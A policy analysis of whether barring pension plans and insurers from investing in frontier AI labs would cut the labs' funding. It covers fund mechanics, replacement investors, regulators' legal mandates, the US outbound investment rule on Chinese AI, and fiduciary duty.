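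Lending provides stronger evidence that refusing to provide money can work. In *Can Finance Save the World?* (2022), Green and Vallée studied banks that stopped financing coal. Coal companies that had depended on those banks borrowed less and were more likely to close plants. A company that relies on a few lenders can't replace them as easily as a listed company can replace a shareholder.

Private labs fall between these two cases. They sell shares to a few dozen chosen investors who can invest very large sums, so the pool of possible buyers is much smaller than the whole stock market. If the labs' shares made up 30% of that pool's investments instead of 3%, the formula would give a rise of about one percentage point when a fifth of the pool refused to buy them. Listing the shares on a stock market would bring the effect back towards the lower figure.

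Even a large effect would not necessarily improve a company's behaviour. Hartzmark and Shue's *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022) found that polluting companies became dirtier when their financing costs rose. Similarly, a lab short of money could cut safety research before the work that brings in customers.

### From the 1979 ruling to a restriction on AI stakes

The venture market that the Labor Department opened up in 1979 was tiny. American funds raised $427 million in 1978, which is somewhat under $1 billion in today's money. Anthropic's Series H alone was about 70 times as large. Start-ups in the 1970s also had few other sources of money, since banks seldom lent to them and wealthy individuals could supply only a limited amount. Today's AI labs can raise money from technology companies and foreign states, and two of the best known can sell shares on an exchange.

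This difference matters more than the size of the 1979 estimates. A new ruling that kept pension plans out would not necessarily cut commitments by eight-ninths, even though commitments were nine times higher after the ruling that let them in. The Volcker Rule is the best precedent for a restriction. It hurt venture firms most in places with few other investors, whereas frontier labs have more willing investors than almost any other private company.

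Restrictions also tend to work more slowly than permissions. A pension plan reassured by the 1979 ruling could commit to a venture fund the next day. If plans lost permission now, funds could keep calling the money already committed to them for five years or more. A government could cancel those obligations or order plans to sell their stakes, but a forced sale would mainly hurt pensioners, since the lab already has the money.

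In the 1970s, doubt about the law was enough to make pension managers, and even endowments, hold back, which suggests that a government can deter investors without banning anything. If the Labor Department warned that it would scrutinize pension plans with large stakes in AI labs, many managers might reduce those stakes well before a court ruled on whether they were imprudent.

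## If these investors had to hold back, who would replace them, and how soon?

In a calm market, a large lab could probably replace money from pension plans and insurers within weeks. A young lab that depends on a few venture funds might take much longer, or might never replace it.

Suppose that from 1 January 2027 the United States barred every American pension plan and insurer from taking new stakes in frontier labs, directly or through a fund. This ban is deliberately broader than any single authority could impose today. On the high estimate, it would remove up to 29% of the money in a round like Anthropic's Series H, or 12% if it exempted state and local plans.

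### Capital calls in the first months

Pension plans would still owe venture funds the money they had already committed when the ban began. In late 2025 venture funds had about $311 billion of commitments left to invest, according to the investment firm Partners Capital, though that figure covers every type of investor and every industry.

If the ban exempted commitments that plans had already signed, funds could keep buying lab shares with pension money for years. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents investors in private funds, publishes a model agreement (ILPA, 2020; full text in Hirschler, 2019) that lets a general partner call money even after the investment period ends, to buy more shares in companies the fund already owns. The model suits buyout funds best, but venture agreements have similar terms.

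If the ban made no exemption, a plan still couldn't safely ignore a capital call. Private Funds CFO, a trade publication, calls the standard penalties for default "draconian". Under the model agreement, an investor that misses a payment has five business days after a warning to pay. After that, it owes 10% interest, must pay for any damage to the fund and loses its votes. The general partner can also sell the investor's stake at half price or take all of it without payment. Delaware law allows partnership agreements to include such penalties, and courts enforce them, according to Business Law Today's *Failure to Make Capital Contribution Does Not Necessarily Result in Reduction* (2014).

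Suppose a plan has paid $60 million into a fund, its stake is now worth $90 million, and it refuses to pay a $10 million capital call. The general partner could sell the stake for half the lower of the first two figures, or $30 million, and the plan would lose $60 million of value. The lab might lose nothing, because the general partner can usually call the missing money from the other investors, as Mayer Brown's *Understanding LPA Default Remedies* (2024) explains.

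### Sitting out one deal

Most barred investors would use an excuse right, which lets an investor skip a particular purchase without defaulting. Under the model agreement, an executive of the plan has five business days after a capital call to certify that taking part would probably cause serious harm, for example by breaking a law that applies to the plan. A plan that merely disapproved of AI labs could use the right only if the general partner had accepted its written policy before the plan joined the fund.

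The general partner can then drop the purchase or charge the other investors more. Suppose a fund is buying $500 million of a lab's shares, and investors with 15% of the fund sit out. The others cover the missing $75 million, so each pays about 18% more (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). An endowment that expected to pay $10 million pays $11.8 million, and the lab still receives $500 million.

The excused investors still owe the fund their $75 million, which it can use to buy other companies. The model agreement divides the cost of each new purchase according to how much each investor has left to pay, so the excused investors cover a larger share of later deals. Over the life of the fund, pension money shifts from the lab to the fund's other companies, and other investors' money replaces it.

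The model agreement suggests that no investor should have to pay more than 50% extra. With that limit, the others can cover the whole gap only if the investors sitting out hold no more than a third of the fund. Pension plans and insurers own 28.6% of the average large private equity fund, or about 37% including money that probably arrives through other funds. If that 37% sat out, the remaining investors could still cover about 94% of the purchase.

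Some funds depend far more on pension money. If corporate and state plans supplied 60% of a fund and all took no part in a $100 million purchase, the other investors would normally owe $40 million, and the general partner could raise that to at most $60 million. The lab would have to find the remaining $40 million elsewhere.

### Smaller funds after one to three years

The ban would have more effect when venture firms raised their next funds. If a firm had raised 28.6% of its last $5 billion fund from pension plans and insurers, and they all stayed away without being replaced, its next fund would be about $3.6 billion. If it put a tenth of each fund into the lab, its investment would fall from $500 million to $357 million. But the firm could still invest $500 million in the lab by using 14% of the smaller fund, which is probably within its limit for one company, and the whole reduction would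 then fall on its other start-ups.

Something similar has already happened without a ban. Figures from Partners Capital show that American venture funds raised 62% less in 2024 than in 2022, while the value of AI deals rose by 58%:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by US venture funds | $224.6 billion | $103.5 billion | $85.7 billion | $45.7 billion |
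| Value of US venture deals in AI | $68.5 billion | $63.6 billion | $108.2 billion | $160.8 billion |

Venture funds could draw on money committed during the boom years, and technology companies and other outside investors paid for part of the deals. A permanent ban would be a harder test because those commitments would eventually run out. Even so, the figures show that AI companies can raise much more while venture funds raise much less.

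New venture firms suffered most from the drop in fundraising. First-time managers raised $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $23.8 billion in the whole of 2021. The ten largest funds raised about 43% of the total.

Many pension plans would probably stay with the leading firms anyway. A side letter could excuse them in advance from every lab purchase, or the firm could run a second fund that bought everything the first did except labs. Firms could also seek more money from foreign states, wealthy families and evergreen funds, which have no fixed end date and keep accepting new investors.

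### Selling old stakes

A plan that wanted to leave a fund altogether could sell its stake, along with the obligation to meet any remaining capital calls, on the secondary market, where investors buy existing interests in private funds. Jefferies' *Global Secondary Market Review* (2026) reported that secondary deals reached a record $118 billion in the first half of 2026 and that specialist buyers had $290 billion available.

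Sellers of venture stakes rarely get full value. Jefferies, an investment bank that arranges such sales, puts the average price at 79% of the stake's reported value, slightly up from 2025. Campbell Lutyens' *Secondary Market Overview Report* (2026) puts it at 68%, down from 74%. The two firms surveyed different deals, and the Campbell Lutyens figure rests on just $2.7 billion of venture stakes. A plan selling a typical $100 million stake might receive between $68 million and $79 million. It would get more for a stake in a fund that owned leading AI companies, because Jefferies found that such portfolios often sold at discounts of less than 10%.

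Those prices would fall if every plan had to sell at once. The ten largest US pension investors in venture capital held $30.37 billion of it in January 2026, about 11 times what Campbell Lutyens counted in half a year. American funds that specialise in buying venture stakes had only $7.3 billion left to invest at the end of 2025, according to *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026). General secondary funds could buy too, but probably at a lower price. The labs could suffer indirectly if investors bought cheap old stakes with money they would otherwise have put into new rounds.

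Shares that a plan owns directly can be harder to sell because private labs control who may buy them. OpenAI has said that any transfer without its written consent is void, and Anthropic took the same position before it listed. But a plan with OpenAI's consent might get a good price. On EquityZen, a platform for trading private shares, 62% of AI deals in the second quarter of 2026 were priced above the company's last funding round.

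### How much unmet demand is there?

Anthropic's Series H shows how fast a lab can raise tens of billions of dollars. In late April 2026 the lab gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to invest. It expected to raise about $50 billion and close the round within two weeks, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site citing TechCrunch. About four weeks later it announced the round, which included $50 billion from investors other than the large cloud companies.

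Some investors couldn't buy as much as they wanted. Quartz (2026) reports that at least one institution willing to invest up to $5 billion couldn't get a meeting with Anthropic's chief financial officer. The full $5 billion would have been more than twice the low estimate for insurers' money in the round, $1.9 billion, and about a quarter of the high estimate for pension plans and insurers together. Existing shareholders also asked for more shares than they could get, according to Silicon Canals.

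Orders for Anthropic's public offering were larger still, reaching nearly $500 billion for $81 billion of stock, according to *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026). In mid-November, *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that bankers were warning some investors to expect fewer shares than they wanted because existing backers would have priority.

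These orders overstate real demand. Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, points out that they aren't binding and that investors ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction. He once placed an order for the whole of Facebook's offering. But the orders would have to be extremely inflated for a ban to leave Anthropic with unsold shares. A ban that removed 29% of real demand would have left less than $81 billion only if real demand was below $114 billion, or 23% of the orders.

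### The likely replacements

| Investor | Evidence of size | How soon it could pay | Willingness to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | $110 billion of OpenAI's March 2026 round and $26 billion alongside Anthropic's listing | Weeks, or longer if the deal includes chips or cloud services | High, but often with commercial conditions |
| Sovereign funds | Three named in Series H, amounts unknown | Weeks for a small, passive stake | High in Singapore and the Gulf, while Norway mostly waits for a listing |
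| Mutual funds | Several large managers in both labs' rounds, amounts unknown | Weeks before a listing, days afterwards | High, but they need cash for daily withdrawals |
| Wealthy families | No reliable total | Weeks with cash on hand, a year or more through a new fund | High, according to surveys |
| Retail vehicles | About $3 billion in OpenAI's round, through banks | Weeks through an existing bank network, months for a new product | High, but fees and fraud are risks |

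Technology companies could replace the most money, and they have a business reason to do so. Anthropic has committed tens of billions of dollars to deals for Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's investment in Anthropic can return to Nvidia as sales. But Anthropic would be replacing a passive pension fund with a supplier that has its own plans for AI. Technology companies can also attach conditions to their money, as Amazon did with $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI.

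Sovereign funds are the closest match for pension plans because they can invest for decades and often accept a passive role. Abu Dhabi's MGX, for example, co-led Anthropic's Series G, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). A large sovereign fund can commit billions of dollars in a single decision, whereas a venture firm might need to persuade dozens of families to provide the same sum.

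In research for S&P Global, Hauerhof and Sandberg (2026) found that more than 75% of limited partners planned to put money into AI over the next 12 months, with strong interest among endowments, wealth managers and family offices, which invest for very rich families. These plans are not commitments, and some of the limited partners were probably institutions that the ban would cover.

Retail investors can buy private shares through special purpose vehicles, companies that hold shares in a single start-up on behalf of many people. Demand moved into this market after Anthropic's 48-hour deadline, and Fortune (2026) described people willing to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers. But buying an employee's existing shares does not fund the lab. Retail vehicles can replace pension money only if the lab agrees to sell them new shares, as OpenAI did through the banks.

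### The effect on a lab's share price

Suppose a lab valued at $900 billion before the new money wants to raise $60 billion. It would sell 60 ÷ 960 = 6.25% of the company. Now suppose the ban removes a tenth of the demand.

If investors had wanted $90 billion of shares at that price, the ban would leave $81 billion of demand, and the lab could still sell all its shares without lowering the price.

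If investors had wanted to put in exactly $60 billion, the ban would leave $54 billion. The remaining investors would need to put in 11.1% more (6 ÷ 54), and the lab might have to cut its price to persuade them. Each 1% price cut attracts 10% more money if replacement is easy, but only 1% more if it is hard. Both rates are assumptions, chosen to show a wide range.

| Situation | Price cut | Value before new money | Share of the lab sold for $60 billion | Cost to existing owners |
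|---|---|---|---|---|
| More demand than shares | None | $900 billion | 6.25% | None |
| Just enough demand, easy replacement | 1.1% | $890 billion | 6.3% | About $0.6 billion |
| Just enough demand, hard replacement | 11.1% | $800 billion | 7.0% | About $7 billion |

The last column shows the value, at the original price, of the extra shares the lab has to sell. Even in the hard case, the lab raises the full $60 billion, and its founders and earlier investors bear the cost. The lab could instead keep its price and accept $54 billion, which might mean buying less computing power. A company whose value more than doubled between February and May 2026 would probably accept an 11% price cut if it needed the money.

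### If the whole market fell

These examples depend on other investors having money and wanting to invest it. If the whole market fell when the ban took effect, those investors would be less able or willing to replace the pension plans and insurers.

In a good market, the ban would cost nothing to the lab in the earlier example, which had $90 billion of demand for its $60 billion round. If a market fall cut everyone's demand by 30%, $63 billion would remain, still enough to fill the round, but the ban would reduce that to $56.7 billion. The lab would then need 5.8% more from the remaining investors, which under hard replacement would mean a 5.8% price cut.

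The real cut could be larger, because investors become more cautious after losses. The average price of venture stakes fell from 88% of reported value in 2021 to 68% in 2022, according to Jefferies, and American venture fundraising fell by more than half the following year. AI companies can lose value too. Within months of listing, SpaceX's shares were 49% below their peak and 15% below the offer price, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Axios also warned that limited partners might lose patience with venture firms if the labs' success didn't last.

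Pension plans often hold back in a downturn even without a ban. When listed shares fall, a plan's private holdings become a larger part of its portfolio, and it may stop making new commitments or sell some old ones to return to its target share. So a ban would block some investments that plans wouldn't have made anyway. But plans must still pay capital calls on commitments they have already signed. A ban that excused them from those calls would remove dependable money just when other investors were free to stop investing.

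### After a lab goes public

Once a lab is listed on a stock exchange, a ban on investing in it becomes easier to obey but less useful. A pension plan can sell its shares on the exchange without the lab's permission and without taking the discount involved in selling a fund stake. Early investors may first have to wait for the end of a lock-up, a period after the listing during which they have agreed not to sell. A regulator could then order a sale without forcing the plan to find a private buyer, but the sale would take no cash from the lab.

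When a lab lists on a stock exchange, pension plans that track an index also become buyers. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December 2026 under the same fast-track rules that SpaceX used, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). It was also due to join the Russell 1000, a broader index, on 11 December, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

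Investment products with more than $800 billion track the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate that these products will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares. JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. If those estimates are right, a plan with $1 billion in these products would own roughly $7.5 million to $15 million of Anthropic without having chosen the company.

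Funds that track the S&P 500 may buy later, because one of the index's rules could keep Anthropic out for at least 12 months (Terzo 2026, *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*). But a ban that covered listed labs would eventually require many plans to leave their usual index funds or pay for versions without the labs.

The lab receives no money when index funds trade its shares, but their demand can support its share price, which helps when it sells new shares or pays employees in stock. Anthropic also needs private funds much less now. When Anthropic announced its Series H, Fortune (2026) predicted that the company "almost surely won't need a Series I".

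Early investors will also have more cash to reinvest once they can sell. Zheng and Wilkins expect private share trading to drop sharply as lock-ups at the biggest companies expire and money returns to investors. Endowments and families could put some of that money into the next generation of labs, but the ban would stop pension plans from doing so.

### Which labs would suffer most?

Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, can sell new shares to the public, so a ban on private stakes would hardly affect them. OpenAI is more exposed while it remains private, but technology companies promised 90% of the money in its last large round.

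A young lab without a technology company behind it has far fewer options. It may be too small for a sovereign fund to consider, and it can't promise a cloud company billions of dollars of business. The pool of money it competes for is also smaller than total investment, because much of that total goes into very large deals. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture money that went to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios. Hauerhof and Sandberg found that rounds of at least $1 billion accounted for 82% of the growth in global AI investment in 2025.

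Suppose such a lab is raising $200 million from two venture funds that get 60% of their money from pension plans. If the plans did not invest and the funds' other investors put in the maximum 50% extra, the lab would receive $120 million. Anthropic could have replaced the missing $80 million with a tiny part of the investor demand it turned away, but the young lab might have to hire fewer researchers or sell itself to a larger company.

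A government could spare young labs by limiting the ban to companies above a certain size. The ban would then mainly cover the labs that could most easily replace pension money.

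## Could regulators lawfully use these powers to slow or steer AI?

A financial supervisor can restrict stakes in AI labs to protect savers or keep the financial system stable, but generally not to make AI develop more slowly or more safely, unless a legislature has given it that aim. Congress has passed such a law for American investment in Chinese AI, but no comparable federal law limits investment in American labs.

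### What supervisors may try to achieve

| Aim | Who has a legal duty to pursue it | What could justify limiting a stake in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Protect savers | Insurance and pension supervisors | The stake is too large, too hard to sell or too hard to value for that institution |
| Protect the financial system | Central banks and financial stability councils | Many institutions would take losses or have to sell at the same time |
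| Change how AI is developed | Legislatures, and any agency they instruct | The lab's work endangers the public or national security |

The mission of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, is typical. According to its *Issues Paper on structural shifts in the life insurance sector* (2025), supervision should keep insurance markets fair, safe and stable for policyholders' benefit and contribute to global financial stability. That covers the first two aims in the table. Some supervisors have secondary objectives, but these rarely help justify slowing or steering AI. Britain's insurance supervisor, for instance, must also support competition and economic growth, which is more of a reason to let insurers invest in AI than to stop them.

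Courts can strike down a decision that an agency makes for a purpose outside its mandate. English judges have held since 1968 that ministers must use their discretion to promote the purposes of the law that grants it, and EU law treats misuse of powers as grounds for annulling a decision. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political significance. A Labor Department rule meant to slow AI by cutting off pension money would be easy to challenge in court.

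An American regulator also must not punish a lab for its opinions. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's insurance regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment. A regulator that pressed insurers to drop a lab because of its executives' political donations would face a similar lawsuit.

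Supervisors who worry about AI's wider effects therefore have to show that those effects threaten savers or the financial system. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, tried this with climate change in November 2024, when it recommended raising the capital charge on fossil fuel companies' shares by up to 17 percentage points. It argued that the shares could lose value in a move to cleaner energy, not that the charge would help the climate. The same increase on a $100 million stake in a lab would require up to $17 million of extra capital, before allowing for diversification. But EIOPA had decades of share prices to study, and a supervisor would have far less evidence about labs.

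Rules based on financial risk could also reduce investment in AI in general, but they would be a poor way to reward safer labs. Suppose an insurer has $50 million in a lab, and an accident there could cost the public $100 billion. A solvency rule counts the $50 million and any effect on the insurer's other investments and claims, but not most of the public's loss. The rule could also impose a higher capital charge for investing in a careful lab with volatile shares than in a reckless one with steady profits.

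### Warnings and stress tests

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that technology companies focused on AI looked particularly overvalued. In December it also warned about the debt companies were taking on to build data centres. When the US Federal Reserve surveyed its market contacts for its November 2025 financial stability report, 30% named a change in sentiment about AI as a risk.

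These warnings were mainly about listed shares and debt. The Bank of England has come closest to examining private labs with a test of private markets, launched in December 2025 with results due in early 2027. The Bank is asking fund managers, banks and institutional investors how they would respond to a severe global downturn. But the test focuses on buyouts and lending to companies, so it will show more about how investors in private funds behave under stress than about the value of their stakes in OpenAI.

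EIOPA's 2025 stress test of European occupational pension funds simulated a sudden change in interest rates. It mainly checked whether funds could find enough cash, for example to meet margin calls on their derivatives. Access to cash would matter to a fund with large private holdings it couldn't sell, but the test did not simulate a collapse in AI shares.

The IAIS looked more directly at the kinds of alternative asset through which insurers would own a stake in a lab, including private equity funds and unlisted shares. Its concerns included uncertain valuations, hidden borrowing and conflicts of interest between insurers and private equity firms. It judged the risk to global financial stability relatively small for now because insurers' exposure is still limited, but said rapid growth could change that. It also said supervisors need more information to judge how concentrated insurers' investments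 are. It recommended no specific changes to its core standards.

In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main federal financial regulators, set up a working group in late 2025 to study how AI could make the financial system more resilient and what risks it might bring. The NAIC's main guidance on AI covers insurers' use of AI to set prices or handle claims. A regulator can do a lot of this work without knowing whether an insurer owns part of an AI lab.

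None of these exercises was designed to measure stakes in private labs. Meanwhile, the SEC is trying to bring more savers into private markets. Law360's *SEC Proposes Expanding Private Market Access* describes the agency's proposals as part of chairman Paul Atkins's push for "responsible retailization".

### State divestment laws

Legislatures can give public pension plans aims that a supervisor couldn't choose for itself. Many American states have ordered their plans to sell shares in certain companies, such as those doing business with Sudan or Iran. A federal judge struck down Illinois's Sudan law in 2007, partly because foreign policy belongs to the federal government. Congress then authorised states to divest from Sudan, and in 2010 it authorised them to divest from companies that invest in Iran's energy industry. A state law about American AI labs would largely avoid the foreign policy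 problem.

Divestment laws usually make an exception when selling would conflict with trustees' other duties. California's 2015 law required its two largest pension plans to sell their shares in companies that get at least half their revenue from mining coal for power stations, but only if the plans' boards decide in good faith that selling is consistent with their duties to members. A similar law on AI labs would let a board keep its stake if it concluded that selling would hurt members.

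Divestment laws often exempt private funds. Florida's 2007 law on Sudan and Iran, for example, does not require the state to leave actively managed funds, including private equity. The state must instead write to the managers and ask them to consider removing the companies covered by the law or offering a similar fund without them. If a state copied this approach for AI, its pension plan could keep a $100 million commitment to a venture fund that owned a stake in OpenAI, as long as it sent the manager such a letter.

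State courts may also block such efforts. In 2024, an Oklahoma judge permanently blocked a law against investing through financial firms that the state accused of boycotting oil and gas. A retired state employee had argued that the state constitution reserves pension money for members' benefit. The state appealed, but the case shows that even a legislature may not be allowed to use a pension plan for a political purpose.

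### The US rule on Chinese AI

The US rule on outbound investment goes much further than these state laws because it covers private funds and applies to all American investors, including pension plans. It restricts investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. President Biden ordered it in 2023 under emergency powers for foreign threats, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. In December 2025 Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The act's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, expressly lets the Treasury secretary prohibit investments.

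The current rule bans investment in any Chinese AI company developing a system that is trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations or meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. For some less powerful systems, investors only have to notify the Treasury. They sent about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, covering both AI and chips, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

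For a pension plan that invests through a fund, the rule works as follows:

1. **Is the fund American?** If so, the fund itself has to obey the rule, and the plan does not count as having bought a Chinese company through it.
2. **If the fund is foreign, what did the plan know when it joined?** The rule can apply if the plan knew that the fund would probably invest in a Chinese company in one of the three sectors. The plan must make a reasonable inquiry. In its explanation of the 2024 rule, the Treasury Department accepts that a limited partner may be unable to learn which companies a fund will buy, but expects it to find out the likely countries and sectors.
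3. **Does an exception apply?** The text in CustomsMobile's *§ 850.501* exempts a limited partner that commits no more than $2 million, or one with a binding contractual assurance that the fund won't use its money for a restricted deal. It also exempts payments on binding commitments that investors signed before the rule took effect.
4. **If no exception applies, what does the fund buy?** If the fund makes a prohibited investment, the plan has broken the rule. If the investment only requires notification, the plan has 30 days to report it.

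The $2 million limit applies to the total an investor commits to the fund and its co-investment vehicles, so a plan with $1.5 million in the main fund and $1 million in a co-investment would exceed it. Almost any large pension plan would exceed it too, so a plan with $100 million in a Singaporean venture fund that might buy Chinese AI companies would want the contractual assurance.

That assurance works much like an excuse right, since the fund's other investors can cover the plan's share, so the Chinese lab still gets the full amount. The rule reduces the supply of American money mainly because it also binds American funds, companies and individuals. A rule that covered only pension plans and insurers would leave those others free to invest.

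The exceptions also reflect the Treasury Department's wish to stop American investors from giving Chinese companies contacts, credibility and management help along with their money. The department exempted listed shares and small limited-partner stakes because they are less likely to bring these added benefits. By that reasoning, a passive pension plan would be among the last investors to restrict. A government worried about the amount of money going to AI labs would need a different rule.

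On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to replace the rule's AI tiers with a ban on investment in covered Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal would also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and add biotechnology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the restricted fields. It uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the bans uncharacteristically broad for this administration.

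Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude many purchases of shares. In 2024 the Treasury refused to exempt small investments in general, because even a small investor can bring useful contacts. Under the new law, according to the law firm Sidley (2026), Americans will also no longer break the rule by directing a foreign institution to join a non-US fund as a limited partner.

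Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026. The current rule stays in force until the Treasury finishes the new one, which the statute requires it to do by 13 March 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

The outbound rule shows that a government can write a workable rule for limited partners that serves a purpose unrelated to their savings. But Congress would have to pass another law to apply such a rule to American labs, since the emergency powers and the COINS Act both concern foreign countries.

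### Plans that hold back by choice

Some pension plans have reduced their exposure to AI without any order from a supervisor. Monte Tarbox, who oversees New York City's five pension plans, was thinking about a possible crash when he turned down a private equity fund with too much AI. 赵 reports that he didn't want people to ask afterwards why the plans had said yes to everything. The plans had over $325 billion and more than 750,000 members in August, according to the New York City Comptroller's *New York City Pension Funds’ Returns for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), so other fund managers have good reason to notice when he turns down a fund.

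His reason was to spread risk, an ordinary reason that a supervisor could also have used. In October 2026 the Ohio School Employees Retirement System, with more than $20 billion, was planning to review its whole portfolio for AI exposure, according to Sina's *担忧集中度风险，大型养老金计划减持AI投资* (2026) ("Large Pension Plans Cut AI Investments over Concentration Risk"). In an Invesco survey of 90 sovereign funds, which 赵 cites, more than half named market concentration as the biggest risk of investing in AI.

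Other plans are scaling back their private-market investments generally. New Jersey's $84 billion investment council cut its private equity and real estate targets in April 2026, and the $89 billion Alaska Permanent Fund cut its targets for private assets by three percentage points in May, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Investors continue retreat from private markets* (2026). Both were responding to financial conditions, but smaller private equity targets could also leave less money for funds that invest in labs.

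Campaigns about how companies use AI have mostly targeted listed companies, where shareholders can vote. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, asked Apple's shareholders in 2024 to support a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Norway's sovereign fund supported the proposal, which failed but won about 37.5% of the vote, a large share for a proposal that management opposed.

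Campaigners targeting a private lab have no such vote. Before committing to a venture firm's next fund, pension plans could ask the firm about a lab's safety work or about its own political spending. The firm might answer if it needed their money, but the leading venture firms can usually find other investors. Once a lab goes public, campaigners can appeal to its shareholders directly, though at Anthropic they would still need the founders' support to win a general vote.

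### The case for acting through investors

Savers have a strong claim to protection because they would bear the losses if AI investments failed, often without having chosen those investments. Their exposure may be larger than the people running their plan realise. Benham and MacLellan, two advisers at Meketa, estimate in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question* that about 48% of the value of a broad index of American shares is linked to AI, under a definition that includes power companies and data-centre builders. They put the figure at 10% to 25% for mature private equity portfolios dominated by buyouts, and higher for recent venture funds. The same few technology companies can appear in a plan's shares, bonds, property and private loans, so a downturn in AI could lower the value of all these holdings at once.

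That is a good reason for supervisors to make plans measure their total exposure, but a weaker reason to single out private labs, because most of a typical plan's AI investment is in listed companies. A plan that sold its lab stake and kept its index funds would still lose heavily in a crash. Benham and MacLellan say only that plans should know what they own and choose it deliberately, not that they should own more or less AI.

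A broader argument is that large pension plans own a slice of almost the whole economy, so if a lab takes a risk that harms other companies, the plans lose money on their other investments. Suppose a $100 billion plan has $300 million in a lab that could double its value by cutting corners on safety. The plan would gain $300 million. But if cutting corners added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that destroyed 40% of the plan's other investments, the expected loss would be about $399 million (0.01 × 0.4 × $99.7 billion). On financial grounds alone, the plan would be better off if the lab were careful.

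The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If faster AI also made the plan's other investments worth 0.5% more, that would add about $499 million and reverse the result. Refusing to invest also wouldn't remove the risk, because other buyers would probably replace the plan, and studies of divestment suggest that the lab's cost of capital would barely change. The argument is a better reason for large investors to support safety laws that apply to every lab than for one plan to sell.

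### Fiduciary duty, politics, expertise and returns

Trustees who use savers' money to influence AI may breach their duty to those savers. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty under ERISA by letting the environmental and social aims of BlackRock, an investment manager, influence its retirement plan. The judge found no breach of prudence and later awarded no damages, but the ruling would worry a trustee who wanted to avoid investing in an AI lab for ethical reasons. The Labor Department's November 2026 proposal would make the duty stricter.

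Fiduciary duty doesn't prevent a plan from refusing a risky investment, and the New York refusal would probably have been easy to defend. Public plans may also have more discretion. In 2024, a New York judge dismissed a lawsuit over several city plans' decision to sell fossil fuel investments, because the members who sued had fixed pensions that the sale would not change. The duty is a serious obstacle for a trustee or supervisor acting alone, but a smaller one for lawmakers, who can rewrite it within constitutional limits.

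Critics also fear that politicians would use pension money for causes they favour. One state might order its plan to avoid labs with weak safety policies, and another might avoid labs whose chatbots it considers politically biased. Public plans already make contested choices like these. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wants to put another $5 billion, about 1.5% of the city's pension money, into private climate investments (Didymus, 2026, *NYC pension chief proposes $5bn private markets climate investment expansion*). Supporters can point out that ministers and legislatures also direct pension money towards private markets, as Britain's new power would allow. In 2022, for example, New York State raised its cap on alternative assets for city and state plans from 25% to 35% (ImpactAlpha, 2025, *How New York City’s pension funds are recycling capital*).

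That reply shows that pension investment is already political, but not that further political control is a good idea. Unlike private pressure from a supervisor, a law with a stated purpose and an exception for members' interests would at least let voters see who made the choice.

Insurance and pension supervisors also know little about AI safety. They employ actuaries, accountants and lawyers, few of whom could judge whether a lab's tests of a new model were good enough. Supervisors could instead rely on a measure chosen by other experts. The outbound rule, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which an investor can apply without assessing how dangerous a system is. But simple measures become outdated, and a large training run can produce a safe model. If the government already has an agency able to judge labs, letting that agency regulate them directly would usually be simpler.

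Finally, savers could miss out on high returns. A global index of AI-related shares beat the market by about 11 percentage points a year over roughly two years, according to Bloomberg figures that 赵 cites. A $10 billion plan that had moved $1 billion out of those shares would have given up about $110 million a year. Kari Vatanen of Elo, a Finnish pension insurer with €36 billion, acknowledges that limiting AI exposure could hurt its returns if AI shares keep beating the market.

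Past returns are a poor guide to the next two years, and the concentration that produced the gains could produce equally large losses. But a supervisor that made pension plans invest less in AI would be imposing its own forecast on savers. If that forecast were wrong and AI shares kept rising, savers would have smaller pensions or have to contribute more.
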